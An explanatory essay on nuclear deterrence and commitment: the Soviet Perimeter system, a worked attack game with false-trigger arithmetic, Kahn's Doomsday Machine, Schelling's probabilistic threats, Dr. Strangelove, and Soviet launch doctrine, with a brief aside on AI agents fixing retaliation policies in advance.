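# The Soviet Perimeter system and AI agents that commit themselves to retaliate

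## Why a threat to retaliate after defeat is hard to believe

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. But once an attack has destroyed a country, retaliating saves none of its people, and an attacker who foresees this may doubt that the country would do it. The best-known case of a state arranging its retaliation in advance is Perimeter, a Soviet and now Russian command system in service since January 1985. It uses missiles carrying radio transmitters to send a launch order to surviving nuclear forces after the country's leaders are dead. Journalists often call it Dead Hand, though some writers use that name for the whole Soviet arrangement for retaliating without the leadership.

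Deterrence means preventing someone from acting by threatening to punish them if they do. Threatening someone to make them act, or undo what they have done, is called compellence. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article on automated launch systems, reports that scholars generally think compellence is harder than deterrence. A threat is credible when its target believes that defying it will bring the punishment. Credibility therefore depends on the attacker's beliefs and only loosely on the defender's plans, since an attacker may believe a bluff or doubt a sincere threat.

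An attacker can doubt that the victim will be able to strike back, or doubt that the victim will want to. In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) quotes Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, who wanted potential aggressors to have neither doubt. Ability depends partly on engineering. In the late 1950s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter complained, in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, that Americans were confusing deterrence with matching the enemy's bombers and rockets, when deterrence depends on the weapons that still work after the enemy has struck. Submarines and hardened silos help weapons survive, but they help much less against a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill a country's leaders or cut their communications before they can order a reply. The missiles may then be undamaged but never receive a launch order.

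A country that has suffered a nuclear attack may have no reason to strike back. Before nuclear weapons, Schell argues, a country that failed to deter an attack would fight and try to win, and that readiness made its threat credible. The strategists of nuclear deterrence gave up on victory at the outset. They wanted the weapons only to prevent an attack, which leaves no purpose for using them after one, and Schell calls this a "monumental logical mistake".

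### A small attack game

The argument is easier to check in a game with invented numbers. One country decides whether to attack another. If it attacks, the victim decides whether to retaliate.

| What happens | Attacker | Victim |
|---|---:|---:|
| Peace | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no answer | +10 | −90 |
| Attack, answered | −100 | −100 |

The victim loses an extra 10 if it retaliates, which represents whatever the survivors could still lose, for example to fallout or another salvo.

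We can solve such a game by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first. The victim moves last. By then the attack has happened, and the victim gets −90 if it holds fire and −100 if it retaliates, so it holds fire. The attacker can foresee this, so it compares +10 for attacking with 0 for peace and attacks. The victim ends up at −90 even though it had a weapon that could have made the attack ruinous for the attacker.

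The problem is easy to miss if both countries are assumed to choose their whole plans at the same moment. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recounts that John von Neumann defined games as sequences of moves in 1928 and then reduced them to this single-stage form. In this form, "stay at peace" paired with "retaliate if attacked" is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its plan alone. The attacker would fall from 0 to −100 by attacking, and the victim never has to retaliate. "Attack" paired with "hold fire" is also an equilibrium. Backward induction rules out the peaceful pair because the victim would refuse to retaliate once attacked.

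All this supposes that the attacker is certain about the victim. Suppose instead that it puts the chance of retaliation at p. An attack is then worth

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

which falls below 0, the value of peace, once p is greater than 10/110, or 1 in 11. That is about 9 per cent. An attacker who sees a 5 per cent chance of retaliation still expects to gain 4.5 points; one who sees a 20 per cent chance expects to lose 12.

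This somewhat weakens Schell's conclusion that deterrence theory gives neither side a reason to refrain from striking first. Retaliation need not be likely to deter an attack if the punishment is large enough. (Schelling had developed a theory of threats that leave something to chance long before Schell wrote.) But the threshold depends on the stakes. If an unanswered attack were worth 50 points, the attacker would need to fear retaliation with a probability above 1 in 3. An attacker that expected to be hit itself would also be harder to deter. If that made "peace" worth −20 to it, the threshold would rise from 1 in 11 to 3 in 11.

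Rose McDermott, Anthony Lopez and Peter Hatemi think the puzzle omits the most important fact about the people involved, which is that they want revenge. *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It* (2017) argues that this desire evolved partly because it deters, that people pursue revenge for its own sake, and that everyone recognises this in everyone else. A threat to launch a second strike can therefore be believable even if the strike would be useless. In the game, surviving leaders who valued revenge at more than 10 points would launch, and the attacker would be deterred if it thought the chance of facing such leaders was greater than 1 in 11. This seems right, but it requires someone angry to be alive and in contact with the missile forces, which a decapitation strike is meant to prevent.

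The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1983) raised a different objection to Schell. He thought Soviet or American leaders would have to be crazy to launch a totally destructive first strike when they could target the silos and bombers that could be used to retaliate. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the game, which includes only one kind of attack. But allowing for limited attacks does not make retaliation any easier to believe. Suppose a limited attack leaves the victim at −40, with most of its cities standing, and retaliating still brings it to −100. Retaliating then leaves the survivors 60 points worse off, compared with 10 in the original game.

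### How losing a choice can help

A defender cannot make its threat believable just by announcing its resolve. As Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) explain in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, a state that would back down has the same incentive to say it will fight as a state that means it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) proposed giving up the freedom to back down.

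In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The seller knows this, so the buyer cannot plausibly refuse to pay more than $16,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them. The buyer would now really refuse, and the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling's general claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

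A commitment is a step someone takes to remove or penalise their own later options, so that they will carry out a threat or a promise. The bet penalises an option, while a bomb that its owner cannot switch off removes one. Schelling observes that a person visibly carrying explosives may deter assault far better if they have no control over them. Self-binding means making a commitment by fixing one's own future policy, without the outsider that the buyer needed.

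If the victim in the attack game is bound to retaliate against any attack, the attacker is certain to get −100 if it strikes and 0 if it does not, so it does not attack. The victim then gets 0 instead of −90, a gain of 90 points from giving up the option not to retaliate, which it would otherwise have used. The commitment has to be conditional on an attack, as Schelling shows with a game of the same structure, because a victim bound to launch whatever happens gives the attacker no reason to hold back. In a phrase Schelling borrows from accident law, the bound party leaves the other with the "last clear chance" to avoid the disaster. For example, if one driver accelerates until they can no longer stop, and the other driver sees this, the other driver has to give way.

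A commitment to retaliate deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. If the victim binds itself in secret, the attacker still expects no retaliation and strikes. Both sides then get −100, which leaves the victim worse off than if it had never bound itself. The other side must also learn of the commitment before it has acted or made a commitment of its own. Schelling imagines two bargainers negotiating by mail who each sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives, and so bind themselves to incompatible positions.

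The other side must also be able to comply. A threat of mutual destruction does not work against an adversary who cannot understand it, or who is too weak to control the people it represents. If the adversary has already bound itself to attack, a counter-threat only makes the catastrophe certain. Sawada and colleagues point out that when some challengers cannot be deterred, committing in advance to fight can make war more likely, because a state that would have conceded must now fight.

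Schelling argues that once a threat has failed to deter an attack, both sides want the commitment undone. The attacker wants to avoid retaliation, and the victim no longer gains anything by carrying it out. An adversary who can see a way out in advance will count on the victim taking it. Even the house buyer's bet has a way out, since the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel it. Schelling therefore advises leaving as little room as possible for judgment when the time comes to carry out the threat.

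One way to follow that advice is to hand the decision to a machine. In a semi-automatic system, machines check the conditions and transmit the order, but a person must still decide to send it. A fully automatic system, once switched on, sends the launch order without a further human decision when its conditions are met. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether removing the person makes a threat more believable. In September 2023, 800 British citizens read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO sent missiles or strike aircraft. Some read that Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, others that a computer would. Those who read the computer version put the chance of a launch about 12 percentage points higher, and 20 per cent of them strongly opposed sending the missiles or aircraft, against 10.9 per cent of those who read the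 Putin version.

Twelve points is more than the gap between zero and the 1 in 11 threshold, which is about nine points. But the respondents were judging a threat made to protect a conquest, which differs from a threat of revenge after defeat, and support for defying it stayed between 42 and 47 per cent. Schwartz and Horowitz ran two further studies, one on 117 Members of Parliament, and describe the evidence from all three as somewhat inconsistent.

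Richard Ned Lebow criticizes this kind of reasoning more broadly in *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006). He argues that Schelling's work on bargaining was unwittingly confined by microeconomics and a parochial American view of the Cold War, and that it misdescribes the crises over Cuba and Vietnam that Schelling used as illustrations. Schelling's own recollection in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* partly supports this. He traces the idea to graduate school and some reviews of a book on game theory, followed by five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations, and he applied it to nuclear strategy only afterwards. Lebow's criticism is a good reason not to read the attack game as a forecast of what governments will do. It is a weaker objection to the conditions for a working commitment, which mostly describe how a commitment can fail.

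Schelling also thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have any simple, universal way of making such commitments. AI agents may change that. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) points out that people can copy, branch and fine-tune them (adjust them by further training), so an owner could try to fix a policy of retaliation in advance and run it in many places at once. Other agents might also inspect the code or run it repeatedly to see what it would do, as Lewis Hammond and colleagues discuss in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Game theorists already study games between programs that read each other's code before acting.

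### Four tests for a commitment to retaliate

The same four tests apply whether retaliation depends on a machine, a submarine captain or software. They are how visible the commitment is, what triggers it, whether anyone can stop it, and how much harm a false trigger would do.

Visibility concerns who can see the commitment and whether they see it before they act. An adversary needs evidence that the commitment exists and some idea of what would trigger it. Even a rumour may help deter an attack, because the threshold for deterrence can be low, but a commitment that no outsider suspects cannot deter anyone.

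The trigger is the event that sets off retaliation. Schelling argues that a threat must attach to overt acts because nobody can observe intentions. He says this may mean choosing a somewhat arbitrary stand-in, such as punishing people for carrying weapons when the real worry is their use. Any stand-in can occur without the thing it stands for, just as someone can carry a weapon and never use it.

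Accounts of Perimeter differ on who, if anyone, could still call off the retaliation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* presents the system as automatic and largely irrevocable, while Schwartz and Horowitz describe one that passes launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker, which would make it semi-automatic. Even people who can intervene may not do so. Hammond and colleagues recall an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system and did not intervene.

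A false trigger is retaliation set off when no attack, or no real breach, has occurred. The attack game has no branch for this, but one is easy to add. Suppose an unbound country faces a probability a of attack over some period. Binding itself removes that danger completely but creates a probability q of launching by mistake, after which the other side replies and both countries end up at −100. The country's expected loss is 90a without the commitment and 100q with it, so binding reduces the expected loss only if q is less than 0.9a. If the chance of attack is 1 in 100, the chance of a mistaken launch over the same period must be below 9 in 1,000. This calculation leaves out the other country, which also loses 100 though it did nothing to provoke the launch.

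## Kahn's Doomsday Machine and Schelling's uncertain threats

On 26 February 1950, a few weeks after President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, four scientists discussed the new weapon on an NBC radio programme. The University of Chicago published the conversation as a pamphlet, *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950). One of the four, the physicist Leo Szilard, described how such bombs could kill everyone on Earth. A hydrogen bomb releases neutrons, and most natural elements become radioactive when they absorb them. A builder could therefore surround the bomb with an element whose radioactive form lasts about five years. The explosion would throw this material into the air, and it would settle as dust across the whole planet over the following years. Szilard calculated that 50 tons of neutrons, from about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, would be plenty.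 P. D. Smith, who wrote *Doomsday Men*, considers this the first mention of a doomsday machine, as Thompson reports in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009).

Szilard thought the weapon mattered because a losing country could use it to force its enemy to stop fighting. If the United States were about to win a ten-year war against Russia, the Russians could announce that they would detonate their bombs and kill everybody unless the Americans stopped. Szilard did not think the Americans could go on, so a country with such bombs would be "invincible". The chemist Harrison Brown asked whether any nation would really kill everyone rather than accept defeat. Szilard said he did not know, but that either side might threaten to do it, and he asked "who will take the risk then not to take that threat seriously?"

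The same reasoning produces the attack game's 1 in 11 threshold, but here the punishment is larger. If retaliation took 1,000 points from the attacker instead of 100, a chance of about 1 in 100 would be enough to deter it. It is hard to say whether an attacker would mind the end of humanity ten times as much as the end of its own country. Szilard's threat could work even if hardly anyone believed it, but the losing country's leaders would still have to decide whether to carry it out, which would kill their own people too.

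The broadcast annoyed David Lilienthal, who had recently retired as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) printed his complaint that the four had offered ideas "the Russians may not yet have thought of". Szilard replied that Lilienthal had objected that the statements were frightening but had not called them untrue, and that people in a burning house ought to hear about the fire. In a footnote, he gave cobalt as an example of a suitable element, and he thought a country like the United States could accumulate 10,000 tons of heavy hydrogen in ten years without appreciable strain, twenty times what his calculation required.

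### Kahn's three machines

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, described three imaginary devices that would retaliate without a decision by leaders. Air Force Magazine reprinted part of the book in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*. Kahn sorted the devices by what they were meant to deter. Type I deterrence prevents a direct attack on the United States, Type II severe aggression against somebody else, and Type III minor provocations.

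Kahn's Doomsday Machine is a hypothetical device, costing perhaps $10 billion, whose only function is to destroy all human life. It sits thousands of feet underground, where no enemy can reach it. A computer connected to hundreds of sensors all over the United States sets it off if, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country. Kahn wrote that, coding errors aside, this fully automatic machine would seem to be the "ideal" Type I deterrent.

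The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine extends the same threat to Types II and III. Its computer is equipped to be "well-informed" about world affairs. The United States writes a detailed criminal code listing everything the Soviets may not do, and tells them that the computer will blow up the world if it detects a violation. Americans could then stop worrying about defence.

Kahn explained that they could not, because the Soviets would rush to build a machine of their own and the two countries would race to publish their codes first. The codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a Doomsday Machine. This is an early description of a commitment race, in which each side gains by binding itself before the other does and both may end up bound to incompatible demands. The trigger is also much worse than the first machine's,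 which relied on sensors to count explosions. A computer enforcing a criminal code would have to determine whether an ambiguous border incident was a crime, and would destroy the world if it classified it as one.

The less exotic Homicide Pact Machine also retaliates automatically against a direct attack, but each country destroys only the other. Kahn added that neither side may "cheat" by buying weapons that could destroy the enemy's forces and so protect its own society. He thought the machine's main advantage was that nobody would be killed by their own equipment, a distinction he expected to matter more to practical men than to intellectuals.

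Summaries of Kahn sometimes confuse the triggers. In *Herman Kahn*, a collection of highlights from Kahn's books, John Wohlstetter (2010) says that the Doomsday Machine responds to Type II and III provocations and that the Homicide Pact Machine destroys the world. In Kahn's own text, the Doomsday Machine responds to a direct attack, and only the first two machines destroy the world.

### Why Kahn rejected the best deterrent he could imagine

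Kahn listed six properties that a deterrent should have. The Doomsday Machine does well on five of them.

| Property | What it requires | The Doomsday Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening | The enemy dreads the punishment | It kills everyone |
| Inexorable | The enemy cannot prevent the punishment | It lies too deep to destroy, and no leader has to survive to give an order |
| Persuasive | The enemy believes the threat | Nobody has to guess whether the victim's leaders would go through with it |
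| Cheap | The owner can afford it | About $10 billion |
| Non-accident-prone | It rarely goes off by mistake | Kahn grants that it would keep this risk low |
| Controllable | People can limit or stop it | They cannot |

Kahn's good marks for cost and safety from accidents both need qualifying. The machine's price was low for a deterrent, since Kahn thought a humiliation over Berlin might push American defence spending to $100 billion a year, ten times as much as the machine. But in a longer passage from the book, he observes that the project would still be expensive enough to attract a searching review, which would raise questions that would end it. He may also have been too generous about accidents, because engineers could test the sensors and the computer separately but could never test the whole system by letting it run to the end.

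The machine's fatal defect is its lack of control. Kahn accepted that it "maximizes the probability that deterrence will work" but still called it totally unsatisfactory, because one must also consider what happens if deterrence fails. In that case the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", and no one can intervene. Replacing the computer with reliable human controls would not have satisfied him either, because he did not think the United States or NATO would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world.

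Kahn compared the people a Doomsday Machine would protect with the people it would put at risk. There were 180 million Americans and about half a billion people in the NATO countries, and Kahn thought they neither should nor would buy a system whose malfunction could kill one or two billion. Some arithmetic strengthens the argument. Suppose the chance of all-out war is 1 in 100 a year and such a war would kill 200 million people, the upper end of what Kahn thought the United States and NATO would reluctantly contemplate. War would then kill an average of 2 million people a year. A Doomsday Machine that cut the chance of war to 1 in 1,000 and never misfired would raise that average to 3 million, because a war would kill all 3 billion people then alive. The machine would have to make war fifteen times less likely just to keep the average at 2 million.

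Kahn thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, than buy the machine. He had once been wary of discussing it, in case a colonel issued a formal requirement for one, and was surprised by how unanimously people rejected it. He found it disquieting that some scientists and engineers did not reject it, and thought they had fixed on making deterrence as effective as possible.

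Kahn thought that every nuclear arsenal raised an awkward question: if risking three billion lives is unacceptable, how many lives may a country risk? People tolerated the possibility of one or two hundred million deaths, he wrote, partly because they thought it remote. The Homicide Pact had many of the Doomsday Machine's faults in a milder form, and it was close to the nuclear war that many people in 1960 already expected, which would be total, automatic and impossible to stop once begun. Kahn considered the idea especially dangerous because it "no longer strikes some people as bizarre".

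Kahn instead wanted to keep some choices between surrender and total destruction. In an article from the same year, he argued that threats of mutual homicide or world annihilation could not control aggression short of a direct attack, because neither enemies nor allies would believe them. He imagined the Soviets gradually squeezing Berlin while American negotiators hinted at something very violent, afraid to be specific because no specific threat would be credible. He concluded that the United States needed forces for limited war, civil defence and, more controversially, a credible ability to start a nuclear war and survive it.

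That last recommendation has a serious drawback, which Thomas Schelling described in an article on accidental war, *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960). What would happen to an enemy after it attacked deters it from attacking. Fear of an American first strike does not deter it, and in a crisis may persuade it to strike first. Kahn knew this, and warned against forces that looked "trigger-happy" or that a surprise attack could wipe out. But a force that would let a country start a war and survive it will frighten the other side however calmly that country behaves. Kahn's case for more control is convincing as an argument against the Doomsday Machine, but less so as an argument for being able to win a war.

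### Threatening less than certain retaliation

Schelling suggested another way to reduce the danger, which was to make retaliation less certain. His argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) starts from the fact that a threat, unlike a promise, has to be carried out only if it fails. Threatening far more than necessary may therefore seem harmless.

This would be true if threats never failed. But the threatener may have misjudged the adversary, or the adversary may not have received the message, or may already have committed itself and be unable to comply. Schelling therefore considers a "fractional threat", in which the threatener commits to a set probability of punishment. If the adversary gains 1 unit by defying an empty threat and loses X units when punished, the probability has to be greater than

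1 / (1 + X)

In the attack game, the loss is ten times the gain, so X is 10 and the result is 1 in 11. Schelling concludes that the threatener should choose the lowest probability that works.

The earlier example of a limited attack shows how much this can reduce the loss from a failed threat. The victim ends at −40, or at −100 if it retaliates, and the attacker's payoffs are unchanged. With no threat, the attack happens and the victim gets −40. With a threat of certain retaliation, the victim gets 0 if the threat works and −100 if it fails, so the threat is worth making only if the chance of failure is below 40 per cent. If the victim instead commits to retaliating with a probability of 1 in 10, a failed threat leaves it with an average of −46, and the threat is worth making as long as the chance of failure is below about 87 per cent.

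The two threats work equally well against an attacker that calculates expected value, because both make attacking worse than peace. An attack is worth −100 to the attacker if retaliation is certain and −1 if the chance of retaliation is one in ten. But the smaller threat leaves very little margin. If the attacker valued success at 12 points instead of 10, it would expect a small gain despite the one-in-ten threat, and it would attack. A defender that does not know the attacker's stakes therefore has to threaten more than the minimum. It also has to commit in advance to letting chance decide whether it retaliates, because after an attack it would still prefer not to.

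### How often a device may fire by mistake

Schelling's second reason for making smaller threats is that a threat may be carried out against someone who has complied. In his example, if a watchdog that is more willing to bite trespassers is also more willing to bite innocent passers-by, a fiercer dog protects the house better but injures more neighbours. The owner of an automatic retaliation device faces the same trade-off between deterring attacks and retaliating against someone who has not attacked.

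Let a be the yearly chance of an attack without the device, b the yearly chance with it, and q the yearly chance of a false trigger. Without the device, nobody answers an attack, and the owner's expected yearly loss is 90a. With the device, an attack leads to retaliation and costs the owner 100, and a false trigger also costs it 100, so the expected loss is 100b + 100q. The owner gains from the device only if

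100b + 100q < 90a, or q < 0.9a − b

If the device cuts the chance of attack from 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent, the limit is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8 per cent a year.

The other country's losses belong in the calculation too. An unanswered attack costs the victim 90 but gives the attacker 10, so the two together lose 80. An answered attack or a false trigger costs them 200. The device reduces their combined loss only if

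200b + 200q < 80a, or q < 0.4a − b

With the same figures, the limit is 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3 per cent a year.

These limits assume the invented payoffs of the attack game. They also assume that each side loses 100 after a false trigger, because the country hit by mistake hits back, and that the probabilities are small enough to add together, ignoring the tiny chance of an attack and a false trigger in the same year. The limits leave out harm to people outside the two countries. Fallout or a Doomsday Machine would kill many such people, and counting them would lower the second limit further.

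If the yearly false-trigger rate is between 0.3 and 0.8 per cent, the device is good for its owner but bad for the two countries together. A government that looked only at its own risks would build it. Over thirty years, even a device with a 0.3 per cent rate has about a 9 per cent chance of firing by mistake, and one with a 0.8 per cent rate has about a 21 per cent chance.

Kahn's audiences seem to have been cautious about this trade. According to John Wohlstetter, Kahn's book reports that most people, given a choice between an invulnerable system with a 1 per cent risk of accidental war and one that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack, preferred the vulnerable one. If they took the 1 per cent as a yearly figure, their preference agrees with the calculation, since 1 per cent is above both limits.

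A fractional threat eases the problem. For example, a device's sensors might wrongly report an attack in 0.5 per cent of years. One version of the device launches whenever the sensors report an attack. The other draws a random number and launches only one time in ten, so nine out of ten false alarms don't cause a launch. If both versions reduce the chance of attack to 0.1 per cent, the expected yearly losses in points are as follows.

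| | Owner | Both sides together |
|---|---:|---:|
| No device | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Always launches | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Launches one time in ten | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The device that always launches helps its owner but leaves the pair worse off than having no device. The one-in-ten device is better for both, assuming it deters equally well. That assumption is doubtful because attackers would have to know the odds, believe them and not value success much above 10 points.

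### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling argues that governments can make retaliation uncertain without drawing random numbers, by relying on events they do not fully control. Saying "we may retaliate" is normally a weak threat because the speaker can still choose, and an adversary will expect the speaker to take the less painful option. The threat becomes believable if the decision is partly outside the speaker's control. Schelling calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance."

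In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who accelerates to a dangerous speed and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker does not have to believe that the driver would crash on purpose, because the danger is already present and lasts until the hitchhiker complies. This works only if there is a speed that carries some risk of death without making it certain. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and always crashed at sixty, the driver would never go that fast, and the hitchhiker would know it.

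International crises can work in the same way. When the Soviet Union does something aggressive, American forces go on alert and people become readier to act quickly, which raises the chance of a false alarm, a panicked officer or a misread signal. Soviet leaders may be sure that no American president would choose all-out war over the dispute, and still be deterred because it might happen anyway. Schelling interprets limited war similarly. Besides the damage it does, small-scale fighting exposes both sides to a risk of general war, which either can reduce by withdrawing. A country that threatens certain war has to fight or lose its credibility if the threat fails, whereas one that threatens a one-in-twenty risk of war still has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding it, without having bluffed.

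In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling illustrated the idea with a modified game of chess. In one version, both players suffer a disaster as soon as one has a queen and the other a knight across the centre line. Competent players never let this happen, and whoever crosses first keeps the other out. This resembles a race to build a Doomsday Machine. In another version, the referee rolls a die while both pieces are across, and the disaster happens only if it lands on one. The second player may now cross as well, and each can stay, hoping the other will retreat first. After four rolls, the chance that the disaster has happened is slightly more than half.

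The chess game also shows a flaw in this method, which is that each risk may be small, but a country that relies on such risks has to take them repeatedly. Over fourteen crises, each with a one-in-twenty chance of war, the total chance of war is just over half. A crisis that ends well is little evidence that the method is safe, because, as Schelling says, someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to decide that the game is safe.

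Kahn and Schelling therefore disagree to some extent about control. Kahn objects to the Doomsday Machine because nobody can control it, but Schelling's threat works because the danger is not completely under anyone's control. In Schelling's crises, though, the danger builds gradually and both sides can still act to reduce it, whereas nobody can do so with Kahn's machine once five bombs have exploded.

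In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling writes that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident may lead someone to make a terrible decision, so the remedy is to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents. Forces that can survive a surprise attack help because their owner can wait for better evidence before responding. The Doomsday Machine would survive any attack, so it has no need to respond quickly. It responds automatically only to make the threat believable, but this removes the decision that Schelling hoped would keep an accident from leading to war.

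### What *Dr. Strangelove* added

In his article, Schelling praised *Red Alert*, a paperback thriller by Peter Bryant in which a cunning American general tries to force the United States into all-out war with Russia. Stanley Kubrick turned the novel into the satire *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). Daniel Ellsberg, who worked with Kahn at RAND, writes in an excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that Kubrick took the name and concept of the Doomsday Machine from Kahn after discussing it with him. Kahn had coined the name but, according to a magazine article on the Norwegian forum Hifisentralen, got the idea from *Red Alert*.

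In the film, a rogue general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has just installed a device that nobody can switch off. Any nuclear attack will trigger it, and it will cover the planet in radioactive "cobalt-thorium-G", a fictional version of Szilard's cobalt. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, objects in a line Thompson quotes that such a machine is pointless if nobody knows about it. The ambassador replies that the Soviets were going to announce it at the party congress on Monday.

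The general could not have been deterred by a machine he had never heard of, and the break-even formula shows how bad a secret device is for its owner. If nobody knows about it, the chance of attack stays at 1 per cent. The highest acceptable false-trigger rate is then 0.9 − 1, or minus 0.1 per cent, so even a device that never misfires leaves its owner worse off. The Soviets in the film had every intention of telling the world and were a few days late. A device that is switched on before its owner announces it is, for those days, all danger and no deterrence. (The real Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years, for reasons of its own.)

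Announcing the machine would not have solved the other problem. The American president did not order the attack, and both governments want to prevent the catastrophe, but a single explosion from one B-52 sets the device off. The sensors work perfectly, but the designers treated a nuclear explosion as evidence that the United States had decided to attack. If a person had been able to stop the retaliation, the general's crime might have destroyed one Soviet target instead of killing everyone.

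Strangelove had considered such a device for the United States. Angry Bear's blog post *Zero-Sum Foolery 2 of 4* quotes a scene in which he says he commissioned a study from the "BLAND corporation" and concluded that the device was "not a practical deterrent". The name is a joke about the RAND Corporation, where Kahn worked, and Kahn had reached much the same conclusion. His version needed about five explosions to trigger it, while Kubrick's needed one, so the bomb dropped in the film would not have set it off. But an enemy that knew the number could drop four bombs without triggering it.

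## How Perimeter sends a launch order after the leadership is lost

Perimeter can send a launch order only after a nuclear explosion, and only if the leaders have authorised retaliation in advance and contact with them has failed. By most accounts, a small crew must then decide to send the order. The machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, by contrast, retaliates for any nuclear explosion, including one that neither government wanted. Perimeter's own missiles carry transmitters instead of warheads, so the system adds nothing to the country's nuclear firepower.

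### A force built to strike second

Through most of the 1960s, Soviet commanders assumed that a crisis would give them time to ready their missiles and send orders. Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, dates the first serious review of strategy to the second half of the decade. Rival design bureaus were promoting missiles suited to different strategies, and their dispute became known as the "small civil war". The government appointed a commission to settle it. The commission recommended a "deep second strike", which meant absorbing an attack and then retaliating with whatever survived.

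This strategy also needed a command system that would work during a nuclear attack. Its designers considered questions such as how many people should take part in a launch decision. They wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That standard does not cover false triggers, in which everyone may follow the rules but be wrong about the attack.

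Planners also considered launching on warning, while the enemy's missiles were still in flight, but rejected it. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to disarm the Soviet Union, so it could wait and still retaliate. It also had little choice, because its radars would detect incoming missiles too late to give its leaders several minutes to decide. American leaders had at least that long because the United States had satellites and forward radars.

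Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission since the 1960s, defined the Soviet terms in handwritten notes on a book Podvig edited. Podvig published the notes in 2019 on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces.

| Soviet term | English equivalent | When the launch order goes out |
|---|---|---|
| *Vstrechnyy udar* | Launch on warning | After sensors report missiles in flight, before any warhead lands |
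| *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | Launch under attack | After the first warheads explode, while others are still on their way |
| *Otvetnyy udar* | Retaliation after attack | After the country has absorbed the attack |

According to Khromov, the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning and would have waited for explosions on its own territory. Many writers translate *otvetno-vstrechnyy* as launch on warning, which makes the Soviet forces sound quicker to fire than he says they were. If he is right, some famous false alarms were less dangerous than people think. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistakenly detected several American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alert false. Podvig argues that nobody would have launched anything on that alert alone.

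Khromov called retaliation after attack the primary option, because it made fewer demands on the equipment and gave leaders more time. Launch under attack became possible only after a large programme in the early 1980s. The missiles had to be able to take off while warheads were hitting neighbouring silos. Hardening the missiles, especially their electronics, cost as much as the hardened silos had a decade earlier.

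Other insiders described plans to launch earlier. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes an interview with General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces. He said the main aim had been to launch as soon as the system detected an attack. Radar would confirm the attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide and the missiles needed another minute to get ready, the missiles would launch less than three minutes before the first impact. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that the real plan was to strike first in a crisis, because well-informed leaders doubted that their systems could survive an attack and respond.

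Korobushin and Khromov may both be right, since a force that can launch within minutes can also wait. Surikov's claim is harder to reconcile with their accounts. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), summarizing the interviews in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, say that a first strike on an enemy preparing to launch remained an option until Leonid Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Khromov's account deserves more weight on the later period, because Podvig has worked through the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee official, and recalls nothing in them that contradicts what Khromov told him.

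Waiting for explosions is risky if the first one may kill the people who would order retaliation. David Hoffman, who wrote the arms race history *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear a decapitation strike in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to base Pershing II missiles in Europe. Kataev told Hines and colleagues that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. Published accounts of PD-59, a 1980 American directive, also suggested that the United States would attack Soviet leaders and command posts early in a war. According to Thompson, after the first Pershings arrived in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact.

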